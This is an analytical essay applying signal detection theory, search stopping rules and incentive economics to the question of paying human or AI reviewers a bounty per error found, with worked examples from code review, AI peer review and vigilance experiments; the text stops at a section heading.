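# Paying reviewers for each error they find: effects on detection, false alarms and nitpicks

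## Review as signal detection: hits, misses, false alarms and ways of paying

Organisations employ reviewers, human or machine, to check software, research papers or the output of AI systems for errors. Most human reviewers earn a wage or a fixed fee. Some organisations instead pay a bounty for each reported error that they accept as real, as software companies have done for security flaws for decades. A reviewer on a bounty can earn more by getting better at telling errors from sound work, or just by becoming more willing to call things errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives a way to measure these two changes separately.

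Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". The chatbot's code checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir", which looks right to a grader (a reviewer of AI output) but also lets the function open files in a folder called "/safedir2". The example comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which compares human contractors with models, including one trained at OpenAI to criticise code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece of code, but they caught fewer of the deliberately inserted bugs than the models did. So errors of this kind are hard to see even for someone who is looking for them.

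Now suppose the grader's employer offers ten dollars for each error found. If the solution contains an error, the grader either reports it (a hit) or overlooks it (a miss). If the solution is sound, the grader either reports an error anyway (a false alarm) or reports none (a correct rejection). Suppose that after the offer the grader catches 60 of every 100 faulty solutions, up from 40. We can't tell from this increase whether the grader has become more skilful, because a grader who marked every solution as faulty would catch all 100.

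*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, have mostly measured the share of targets that people catch and have read a fall in that share as failing attention. But people also catch fewer targets when they start to demand more evidence before they respond. Researchers can distinguish the two causes by also counting false alarms. When people get worse at telling targets from non-targets, hits fall and false alarms rise, but when they become more cautious, both fall. Similarly, a bounty that makes reviewers better at telling errors from sound work raises hits and lowers false alarms, while one that only makes them more willing to report a suspected error raises both.

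Studies still commonly count the errors found but not the false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and made 512 comments, while the weakest caught 30 and made 125. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, though one made 704 comments and caught 66 errors. Litvak did not check the comments that matched no planted error, so some may be false alarms and others may be real faults already in the papers.

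### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is based on the assumption that every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty items give more on average, but sound code that looks odd can give more than broken code that looks clean. If we plot the items by amount of evidence, the sound ones form one bell curve and the faulty ones form another that overlaps it, further to the right. The reviewer reports an error whenever the evidence passes some cut-off.

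Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the point halfway between those centres. Both follow from two proportions, the hit rate H (the share of faulty items that the reviewer reports) and the false alarm rate F (the share of sound items that the reviewer reports):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

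Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the centre, that has a proportion p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who reports sound and faulty items equally often has a d′ of 0. A reviewer with a high c wants a lot of evidence before reporting, and one with a negative c leans towards reporting. The formulas assume that the two curves have the same width. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard methods of calculation. The word "sensitivity" can mislead because in medicine it means the hit rate, and *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, a study of people judging mammograms, avoids it for that reason.

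Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three AI models from Anthropic review the same 90 patches, or proposed code changes, to the web framework Django. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The researchers varied an effort setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The experiment involved no payment, so it doesn't test the effects of pay, but it includes one reviewer of each kind. The last two columns below, calculated from the counts, show what the formulas add.

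| Model and effort | Wrong patches rejected (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | 12 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 20 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Opus 5.5, low | 18 | 2 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.76 |

For Opus at low effort, the hit rate H is 18/55, or 0.33, and z(H) is −0.45. The false-alarm rate F is 2/35, or 0.06, and z(F) is −1.58. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives a d′ of 1.13, and multiplying their sum by −1/2 gives a c of 1.01.

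Haiku, the smallest of the three models, caught eight more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but it also rejected five more correct ones, and its d′ fell. That drop could easily be chance, because there were only 35 correct patches. Three of the medium-effort reviews also returned no readable verdict, and Shen and colleagues counted those as rejections. Haiku therefore probably became more willing to reject patches but no better at choosing which ones to reject. At ten dollars a hit, a human reviewer with the same results would have earned $120 at low effort and $200 at medium.

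Opus, by contrast, caught eleven more wrong patches with no extra false alarms, and its d′ rose by half a point. Its c also fell, but c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, so moving the faulty curve to the right lowers c even if the reviewer's cut-off stays where it was. A fall in c alone is therefore weak evidence of a looser standard and has to be read together with F.

### The ROC curve, prevalence and precision

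A reviewer with fixed sensitivity can still choose how readily to report errors. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows all the results open to that reviewer. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 who accepts a false alarm rate of 5% gets a hit rate of 26%. With the same d′, the hit rate rises to 50% at a false alarm rate of 16%, to 69% at 31%, and to 84% at 50%.

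Researchers can trace such a curve by asking for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. In the mammogram study, observers rated how abnormal each image looked, and the researchers calculated hits and false alarms at each cutoff for "abnormal" from 10 to 90, in steps of ten. Pay moves reviewers along their existing curve if it only makes them readier to report errors, but moves them to a higher curve if it makes them read better. Finding the point on the curve that earns a reviewer the most money under a given bounty requires a separate calculation.

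How much good a given point on the curve does depends on prevalence, the share of checked items that contain an error. The payer usually cares about precision, the share of reported errors that are real, and precision can collapse while the reviewer's habits stay the same:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

where p is the prevalence. In the sample that Shen and colleagues used, 61% of the patches were wrong, and 29 of the 31 rejections by Opus at medium effort were right, a precision of 94%. They also counted how many benchmark-passing Django patches fail stronger tests in a larger public collection, and got 16.7%. Out of 1,000 patches with that prevalence, the same reviewer would reject 88 wrong ones and 48 correct ones, and precision would be 65%. For Haiku at medium effort it would fall from 74% to 27%.

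Prevalence can be much lower. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts it well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, whereas laboratory tasks typically use 50%. At 1%, about one in twelve of Opus's rejections would be right. This calculation assumes that H and F stay constant, but people tend to report less readily when targets are rare. It still explains why a scheme that works well on a test set where half the items contain errors can overwhelm an organisation with false reports in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

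### When one document holds many errors

The laboratory task behind these formulas has one question per item and two possible answers. Only accepting or rejecting solutions is close to this task, but writing a list of comments on them or refereeing a paper is not.

A document can hold several errors, so a reviewer can hit some and miss others in the same reading. There is also no fixed number of chances for a false alarm. Calculating d′ requires F, the share of sound items wrongly flagged, but nobody can say how many sound items a page of argument contains, or how many wrong complaints a determined reviewer could make about it.

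Radiologists have the same trouble with scans that show several lesions, so they use free-response curves. *A Comprehensive Review of Performance Metrics for Computer-Aided Detection Systems* (Park, 2024) explains that the vertical axis is still the share of real lesions found, but the horizontal axis is the average number of false marks per scan, which has no upper limit. This average can mislead, because one scan with 100 false marks and 99 scans with none give the same figure as one false mark on each of 100 scans. Those are different problems for a payer, since one careless reviewer is easier to deal with than a hundred slightly careless ones.

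Using a single verdict per document makes it possible to calculate d′ again, but hides whether the reviewer found the actual error. Park describes a scan that contains nodules but on which the software's most confident mark is on healthy tissue. The scan still counts as correctly flagged. Similarly, a grader can reject a faulty solution for an unrelated reason. Shen and colleagues therefore had AI models categorize the complaints given in each rejection of a wrong patch, and found that most rejections named the defect that the failing test checks.

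Park also describes a compromise, which plots the share of individual lesions found against the share of healthy scans that receive at least one false mark. Both axes then have a maximum of one. This method requires some of the material to be free of errors. In real review work, nobody knows in advance which material that is, and this is one reason to plant known errors.

Errors also differ in seriousness, but a plain count gives a security hole and a misspelt comment the same value. The X-ray study *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* weights lesions so that each patient's weights add up to one, which keeps patients with many lesions from dominating the result. A payer could also use weights to make serious errors count for more, provided someone is willing to judge how serious each one is.

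### Nitpicks

A nitpick is a report of a real but trivial fault. In the "/safedir" example, the AI critic found the security hole but also complained that the function opens files only for reading, which might not suit some other use. The complaint is accurate, but nobody had asked for the function to do more. McAleese and colleagues say that the critic overstated the severity of its other points, and for this reason they had contractors rate nitpicks separately from invented bugs. They also found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the important bug, and that longer critiques contained more nitpicks and more invented bugs.

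Nitpicks fit badly into the four outcomes. The fault exists, so a nitpick counts as a hit if the only test is whether the report is true. But the organisation gains almost nothing from it and spends time reading it, as with a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer files five reports, of which one identifies a serious error, three are nitpicks and one is wrong. Precision is 80% if nitpicks count as hits and 20% if they count as false alarms. Neither figure describes the reviewer well, so it is better to count nitpicks separately.

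Nitpicks are common enough to matter. According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), roughly 75% of code review comments in classic studies concern maintainability (readability, naming, structure) rather than whether the code works. Many of those comments are worthwhile, but *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study that classed 44.47% of review comments as not useful, and describes reviewers who focus on coding style and don't discuss deeper problems.

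A reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most errors. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 code changes, each with one known defect. AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. Its other comments were not necessarily trivial, since some may have identified real defects that the benchmark had not labelled. Even so, a bounty on "useful comments" would have paid well for reviews that missed most of the known defects.

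The obvious remedy is to pay only for errors that matter, but this makes the job harder for the adjudicator, the person or process that decides whether a reported error is real and earns the money. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct and, if it was, how significant it was. Two scientists judging the same criticism agreed 85.8% of the time on correctness and 59.9% of the time on significance. The gap is partly because significance had three levels and correctness had two, but it remains wide after correcting for chance agreement (0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance, on a scale where 1 is perfect).

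The same data show that many correct criticisms are not worth paying for. For the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper, 92.3% of criticisms were correct, but only 48.2% were correct, clearly significant and backed by enough evidence.

Even whether a patch is wrong can be too uncertain to base payment on. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 patches against written rules, they changed 11 of the labels. Of the 55 patches they finally labelled wrong, 32 failed to deliver behaviour that the original request may not have required. A reviewer on a bounty would have good grounds to argue that any of those 32 was right or wrong, depending on which paid more.

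### Ways of paying, and what a test would look like

Five pay schemes cover most of what experimenters and organisations have tried or proposed. They differ in which of the four outcomes affect the reviewer's pay.

| Scheme | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay: a fixed fee or wage | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Accuracy bonus: extra pay for being right overall | earns | no gain | no gain | earns |
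| Per-error bounty | earns | no gain | no effect | no effect |
| Bounty with a charge for wrong reports | earns | no gain | costs | no effect |
| Prize for finding everything | counts towards the prize | forfeits the prize | no effect | no effect |

The table leaves out nitpicks because how they are classified depends on the adjudicator. An adjudicator who checks only whether a fault exists will pay for nitpicks under either kind of bounty, and a charge for wrong reports will not discourage them.

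An experimenter can test per-error pay by giving reviewers the same mixture of faulty and sound items, paying some a flat fee and others per error, and comparing d′ and c between the two groups. If per-error pay only makes reviewers more willing to report errors, hits and false alarms will rise together along one ROC curve, with c lower and d′ unchanged. If it makes them read more carefully or search for longer, d′ will rise, and they will catch more errors at the same false-alarm rate. Both can happen at once, and d′ could also fall if reviewers rush through the items looking for easy errors. With whole documents, the experimenter can compare serious errors found and wrong reports made per document, counting nitpicks separately. A study that includes no sound work, or counts only accepted reports, cannot distinguish these results.

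## What theory predicts when each error found earns money

A reviewer who is paid per error and wants to earn as much as possible must decide how sure to be before reporting an error, how long to keep looking, and which kind of error to look for. Signal detection theory covers the first decision, the mathematics of search covers the second, and the economics of jobs with several duties covers the third. The calculations assume that the reviewer cares only about money and time, so they show the direction in which a pay scheme changes behavior, but real reviewers may change less.

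### The cut-off that earns the most

Suppose a reviewer has looked at an item and puts the probability that it contains an error at q. Write V_H and V_CR for what a hit and a correct rejection earn, and C_M and C_FA for what a miss and a false alarm cost. Reporting an error is then worth qV_H − (1−q)C_FA on average, and passing the item is worth (1−q)V_CR − qC_M. Reporting pays better when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_H + C_M}$$

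The left-hand side is the odds that the item contains an error. Before the reviewer looks, these odds are p/(1−p), where p is the prevalence. The evidence then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often faulty items give evidence of that strength than sound items do. (On the two bell curves, it is the height of the faulty curve divided by the height of the sound one.) So the reviewer should report an error whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

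$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_H + C_M}$$

Signal detection theory has included rules of this kind since it began in the 1950s, and Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the full derivation. The criterion c is the logarithm of β* divided by d′, so it is the sum of a prevalence term and a payoff term. The two terms can shift the criterion in opposite directions. In Landy's example of airport security, bombs are so rare that a screener should require strong evidence, but missing one is so harmful that weak evidence should be enough.

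For a bounty B on each hit and a charge L for each false alarm, with nothing for the other two outcomes, the rule is simpler. The reviewer gains qB and loses (1−q)L on average by reporting, and should therefore report when

$$q > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

With a $10 bounty and a $2.50 charge, the threshold is 20%. Medical statisticians use the same relation to infer how people weigh two harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. He must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

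If L is zero, the threshold is also zero, and the reviewer should report an error in every item, even those they haven't read. The table shows what happens between these extremes when one item in ten contains an error and each hit earns $10.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Charge per false alarm | Reports when q exceeds | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $10 | 50% | 24% | 1.3% | 66% |
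| 1.5 | $2.50 | 20% | 58% | 9.8% | 40% |
| 1.5 | $1.11 | 10% | 77% | 23% | 27% |
| 1.5 | none | 0% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 2.5 | $10 | 50% | 64% | 1.7% | 81% |

In the first row the payoffs are equal, so β* equals the prior odds against an error, which are 9. The logarithm of 9 is 2.20, and dividing it by 1.5 gives a c of 1.46. The faulty curve is centred 0.75 standard deviations above the midpoint and the sound curve 0.75 below it, so the cut-off is 0.71 above the faulty centre and 2.21 above the sound one. The areas beyond the cut-off are 24% of the faulty curve and 1.3% of the sound curve. In the third row the charge is a ninth of the bounty, which offsets the rarity of errors and makes β* equal to 1.

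The reviewer in the third row catches 77 of the 100 errors in a batch of 1,000 items but also sends in 204 wrong reports. The more skilful reviewer in the last row catches 64 errors and sends in only 15 wrong reports. Someone who counted only the errors caught would still prefer the first reviewer.

A lower criterion can still be worthwhile for the payer. In the third row, the payer gets 53 more real errors and 192 more wrong reports than in the first, or about 3.6 wrong reports for each extra error. That is a good trade if the errors are security holes and an adjudicator can dismiss a wrong report in five minutes, but not if each wrong report sends an author back to the laboratory for a week.

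With the $10 charge in the last row, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 earns about $117 on 1,000 items, and one with a d′ of 2.5 earns about $495. With no charge, either can earn $1,000 by reporting everything. So in a task with simple yes-or-no verdicts, a bounty without a charge gives reviewers no reason to become more accurate.

An accuracy bonus of $10 for every correct verdict leads to the same cut-off as a $10 bounty with a $10 charge, because only the differences between payoffs matter. When errors are rare, the bonus gives little reward for looking. The reviewer in the first row judges 91.2% of items correctly, but could get 90% right by passing everything unread. Under flat pay, all four payoffs are zero, so the formula doesn't determine a cut-off, and the reviewer's choice depends on instructions, habit and conscience.

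Most reports take some effort to write, which acts as a small charge on every report, right or wrong. If writing one takes time worth s, a reviewer on a bounty without a charge should report when q exceeds s/B. Five minutes at $25 an hour is worth about $2.08, so the threshold is 21% for a $10 bounty but only 2% for a $100 bounty. For the reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, raising the bounty from $10 to $100 would lower precision from about 41% to 14%. A higher bounty therefore makes reports worse on average, unless the charge rises with it or the money also makes people look harder. Anything that makes reports quicker to write, such as a language model that drafts them, also lowers the threshold.

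People shift their criterion in response to pay, though not always as far as the formula implies. In the 1998 study *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?*, ten people inspected pictures of computer chips under various defect rates and payoffs. The model that fitted best was a form of expected utility, in which people weigh outcomes by how much they value them rather than by the money alone. The model also needed a "sluggish beta", meaning a criterion that moves less than it should given the payoffs and defect rates.

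### How pay could raise sensitivity

The formula for β* treats d′ as fixed, but a reviewer of code or a long document decides how long to read. Reviewers usually also have to say what the error is, so they have to search for errors and can't collect bounties on items they haven't read.

Suppose t hours of reading uncover any given error with probability 1 − e^(−kt), where k is the detection rate. If k is 1 per hour, the reviewer finds half the errors in the first 42 minutes, half the remainder in the next 42, and so on. This is the standard formula for random search. *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (Tatsuno and Kisi, 1982), for example, applies it to a sensor searching for an object that may not be there.

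If the document contains n errors on average, each find earns B and an hour of the reviewer's time is worth w, the expected gain from reading for t hours is

$$nB(1 - e^{-kt}) - wt$$

At time t, further reading brings in money at the rate nBke^(−kt) per hour. The reviewer should stop when this has fallen to w, which happens at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{nBk}{w}$$

If nBk is less than w, even the first minute doesn't pay, so t* is zero. The table uses k = 1 per hour and w = $25 per hour.

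| Errors per document (n) | Bounty | Reading time | Share of errors found | Average payout per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 | none | 0% | $0 |
| 0.5 | $100 | 42 min | 50% | $25 |
| 0.5 | $200 | 83 min | 75% | $75 |
| 0.5 | $400 | 125 min | 87.5% | $175 |
| 0.1 | $200 | none | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1 | $500 | 42 min | 50% | $25 |

Each doubling of the bounty adds another 42 minutes of reviewing and halves the share of errors that the reviewer misses. This gets expensive, because the payer also pays the higher bounty for errors that the reviewer would have found anyway. Raising the bounty from $100 to $200 adds $50 to the average payout per document, and the reviewer finds on average one more error in every eight documents, so each additional error costs $400. Raising the bounty from $200 to $400 increases that cost to $1,600.

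The bottom two rows show the effect of rarity. With a $200 bounty, a reviewer reads for 83 minutes when half of the documents contain an error, but doesn't open the file when only one in ten does. To produce the same search, the bounty has to rise in proportion to the rarity of errors. Tatsuno and Kisi reach the same condition for a single hidden object, which is worth searching for only if the chance that it is there, times the detection rate, exceeds the hourly cost of searching divided by the object's value.

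Software engineers use the same formula to decide when to stop testing a program and release it. Their version, which Okumoto and Goel published in 1980, replaces the bounty with the money a company saves by fixing a fault before release instead of after. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, describe the case in which testing costs so much that it is best not to test at all.

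The comparison shows how large a bounty must be for a reviewer to search as long as the payer wants. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, illustrate the rule with a fault that costs $100 to fix before release and $15,000 afterwards. If a reviewer's time costs the same as the company's testing, the reviewer would search as long as the company wants only if the bounty were the full $14,900 saving. With a bounty of $200 and a k of 1 per hour, the reviewer would stop 4.3 hours sooner. A company that paid out the full saving would gain nothing from the finds, so it will normally offer less and get a shorter search than it would choose if it did the reading itself.

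### What reviewers don't know about the errors

A reviewer has to estimate n and k, and estimates made partway through a search can be poor. Nagaraju and Fiondella tried the stopping rule on a record of 397 software faults, updating the estimates as the faults came in. The rule first recommended release after 30,500 units of testing time. Releasing then would have cost 21% more than releasing at 79,397 units, when the cost was lowest.

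Reviewers can learn about the number of errors from what they find. Ferguson (1994), in *A Poisson Fishing Model*, studies when an angler should leave a lake with an unknown number of fish, and lists proofreading and software testing among the applications. If the number of fish follows a Poisson distribution with a known average, each catch leaves the expected number of remaining fish unchanged, so the angler should fix a leaving time in advance and ignore the catch. If the average is uncertain, each catch suggests that the lake is well stocked, which is a reason to stay.

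Reviewing is closer to the second case. A reviewer who finds two errors on the first page will suspect that the author was careless and keep reading, while one who finds nothing for half an hour will suspect that the document is clean. A bounty therefore leads reviewers to spend more time on documents with obvious errors and less on those whose only errors are well hidden.

The smooth curve in the formula also depends on random search. Ferguson mentions birds that forage systematically, without covering the same ground twice, and many reviewers similarly read from the first page to the last. *Stopping rules for proofreading* (Ferguson and Hardwick, 1989) therefore counts whole readings instead of hours, with a cost for each reading and for each misprint that remains at the end. Suppose each reading takes an hour and catches half of the remaining errors. With n at 0.5 and time at $25 an hour,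 the first reading pays if the bounty is above $100, the second if it is above $200 and the third if it is above $400. Raising the bounty from $110 to $190 would therefore not make another reading worthwhile.

### When longer search also adds false alarms

Per-error pay works best when reviewers report only errors they can demonstrate, for instance by running the code and watching it fail. These reviewers raise almost no false alarms however long they search, so extra time increases only their hit rate, and d′ goes up.

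In other work, longer reading also turns up more sound passages that look wrong. Suppose the reviewer in the previous table makes one wrong report for every ten hours of reading, always applying the same standard of evidence. With half an error per document, 100 documents would give these results:

| Bounty | Real errors reported | Wrong reports | Precision | Error-free documents with a wrong report |
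|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25 | 7 | 78% | 7% |
| $200 | 37.5 | 14 | 73% | 13% |
| $400 | 44 | 21 | 68% | 19% |

Real errors run out as the reviewer finds them, but passages that look wrong keep turning up at the same rate, so precision falls. However, d′ rises from 1.5 at $100 to 1.8 at $200, if we take the share of errors found as the hit rate and the last column as the false alarm rate. The reviewer has become better at separating faulty documents from sound ones, though a payer who watched only precision would conclude that the higher bounty had made the reviewer sloppier.

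Reviewers search for suspicious passages and then judge them, and pay can affect either step. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001) modelled inspection as a search followed by a decision, where the best setting for one didn't depend on the other. The ten people who then did the task showed some of this independence, but they also often used simple rules, such as always stopping after one scan or rejecting every possible defect they had spotted.

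Extra time can also improve a reviewer's judgment if they use it to reread doubtful passages. When each look gives independent evidence, d′ grows with the square root of the number of looks, so raising it from 1.5 to 2.5 takes nearly three times as many looks. But a second look by the same person is rarely independent, because someone who misunderstood a passage the first time will probably misunderstand it again.

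This is why pay can't make up for missing knowledge. In the "/safedir" example, a grader who doesn't know how the path check can fail will read the faulty line as correct every time. For that grader and that error, k is zero, so no bounty makes the search worthwhile. A reviewer who can recognise only 60% of the errors in a document will never find more than 60%, however much each one earns.

Money might still help indirectly. The grader might spend the extra time running the code on odd inputs or reading about how path checks fail, and a generous bounty may attract people who already know how they fail. An experiment that recruits reviewers first and then randomly assigns them to pay schemes can detect the extra testing, but not the change in who applies.

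### Why a uniform bounty brings nitpicks

A reviewer also chooses what to look for. Suppose checking wording and formatting turns up six trivial faults an hour, while checking the logic turns up one serious error every two hours on average. If every accepted report earns $10, checking wording and formatting pays $60 an hour and checking the logic pays $5. A reviewer motivated by money will look for serious errors first only if each one pays more than 12 times as much as a trivial one.

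Nitpicks eventually run out, but this may not lead reviewers to look for serious errors. If a reviewer starts by finding six nitpicks an hour, and the rate falls as the reviewer finds more, with a k of 1 per hour, nitpicking pays better than looking for serious errors for the first two and a half hours. A reviewer whose time is worth $25 an hour would stop after 53 minutes, with three or four nitpicks reported, because neither activity would then pay that much.

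Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argue that when a job has several parts, paying for one part makes people work harder and also draws their attention away from the others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to come at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking. They also note that piece rates in factories can raise output but lower its quality if only quantity is easy to measure.

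Holmström and Milgrom (1991) prove that in some cases the best contract contains no incentive pay. They consider a builder who divides time between something the customer can measure, such as finishing on schedule, and something the customer can't, such as attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, a fixed fee is better, because any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to neglect detail completely. The proof assumes that people do some work without a bonus, because they like working up to a point. Similarly, in reviewing, when an adjudicator can't tell serious errors from trivial ones, a flat fee may lead reviewers to find a larger number of serious errors than a bounty does, provided they make some effort without a bounty.

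The result depends on the two activities competing for time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for the general case. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay for the measurable activity is

$$\alpha = v_1 - v_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values to the payer of a little more effort on the measurable and the unmeasurable activity, respectively. C₁₂ is how much effort on one activity makes further effort on the other more burdensome, and C₂₂ is the same effect within the unmeasurable activity. The payer should offer less than v₁, possibly even a negative amount, if the activities compete (C₁₂ is positive), and more than v₁ if they help each other (C₁₂ is negative).

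Which case applies to reviewing depends on how people read. A proofreader who skims for misspellings isn't following the argument, so looking for misspellings competes with looking for flaws in the argument. A programmer who works through a function line by line may notice a badly named variable and a security hole in the same pass, so paying for the first partly pays for finding the second. The calculation with the factor of 12 assumes that the two activities compete completely, so its result is at the pessimistic end of the range.

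A payer can encourage reviewers to search for serious errors by paying more for them or less for everything else. Paying nothing for nitpicks removes the incentive to look for them, but only if the adjudicator can recognise them. In the example, nitpicking pays better again if the adjudicator mistakes more than one nitpick in 12 for a serious error. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because it also raises the return on misjudged nitpicks. Such mistakes are likely to be common, given how often the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues disagreed about significance.

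Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design also suggests giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A software company could leave naming and formatting to an automatic checker, or to someone paid by the piece, and pay a different reviewer a fixed fee to look for logic errors.

### Predictions for experiments

When reviewers give quick verdicts and more effort adds little, a bounty without a charge for false alarms should raise hits and false alarms together and leave sensitivity (d′) unchanged. Adding the charge should lower both hits and false alarms. Only the ratio of charge to bounty should affect the criterion (c), so doubling both should change c only if it changes d′.

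If effort does matter, the amounts should matter too, so doubling both amounts should lengthen the search and raise d′. The longer search is easiest to see on items that contain no error, because reviewers keep searching those until they reach the quitting threshold, the point at which they give up and answer that nothing is there. Time spent on such items should rise with the bounty and fall as errors become rarer. Accuracy should improve most among reviewers who would otherwise have stopped early, and hardly at all when the errors require knowledge that the reviewers lack.

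When reviewers check whole documents, paying the same amount for every accepted error should increase the number of reports and the share of them that are nitpicks. The number of serious errors found should stay level or fall if looking for nitpicks takes effort away from looking for serious errors, and rise if careful reading uncovers both.

The theory can be tested with tasks in which people watch a display for hours. The display sets the pace, so watchers cannot choose how long to search, and the only effort they can add is attention. If pay raises their sensitivity, the gain should be largest late in the session, when unpaid watchers' attention has had time to lapse.

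## Experiments on pay in long monitoring tasks

People who watch for rare signals catch fewer of them as the session goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth reported it in 1948, using a two-hour task in which observers watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements. It can appear within three minutes in a task described by Skinner and Giesbrecht, in which people watch a stream of images, most shown for 0.8 seconds, and respond to the few shown for 1.12 seconds.

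How much pay can reduce the decrement depends on its cause. Pay shouldn't help much if some mental resource runs out and observers can no longer tell signals from non-signals. It might help if they have started to demand more evidence before reporting a signal, or if their minds have wandered.

### Why detection falls

The table shows a hypothetical observer who starts with a d′ of 3 and catches 84% of signals. Any one of three changes could lower that detection rate to 69%.

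| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 6.7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, with attention absent 18% of the time | 69% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The last row assumes that the observer reports nothing during a lapse, so hits and false alarms fall by the same proportion. Because the formulas have no term for lapses, the effect of lapses appears as a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Pay that only kept people awake would therefore raise the calculated d′ without improving their ability to judge a signal they were attending to.

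False alarms distinguish the rows, but monitoring tasks produce very few of them. In a block with 90 non-signals, this observer would make about two false alarms at the start and, with a stricter criterion, fewer than one later. An experimenter who records none in either block usually enters half a false alarm for both. The calculated d′ then drops by half a point because hits have fallen, whatever caused the fall.

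This problem is behind a long dispute over whether people lose sensitivity during monitoring or shift their criterion. Raja Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the task loads memory, such as when people must compare each item with a remembered standard. In other tasks, he concluded, the criterion shifts. A 1995 review of 42 studies found consistent losses of sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) replied that most of this evidence was weak, because a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity when false alarms are close to zero.

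Thomson and colleagues ran an online task in which people pressed a key for words naming four-legged animals, and added lures such as "canary" and "lobster" to get more false alarms. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), in *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, repeated the task in a laboratory with 130 students. Over about twelve minutes, hits and false alarms both fell, the criterion became stricter, and sensitivity (d′) rose. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings Discussed in Thomson*, had already objected to the method. With lures in the task, people have to tell animals from lures, lures from ordinary words and animals from ordinary words, and each distinction has its own sensitivity. The lures also lowered the hit rate, so they did more than add false alarms.

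Another approach varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report it at each strength. A stricter criterion moves this curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses of attention lower its maximum, because an inattentive person misses even obvious signals. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* used this method with 99 young adults and found all three changes. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* used it with 356 people, in fast and visually noisy conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity. It found stricter criteria and more lapses, but decisive evidence against lower sensitivity. A reanalysis in the same study traced an apparent loss of sensitivity in earlier data to a badly specified model.

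A stricter criterion and lapses are therefore both well supported as causes, while lost sensitivity is doubtful. This is fairly encouraging for anyone who hopes to improve monitoring with money, since incentives could plausibly affect the first two.

### Rewarding hits and charging for misses

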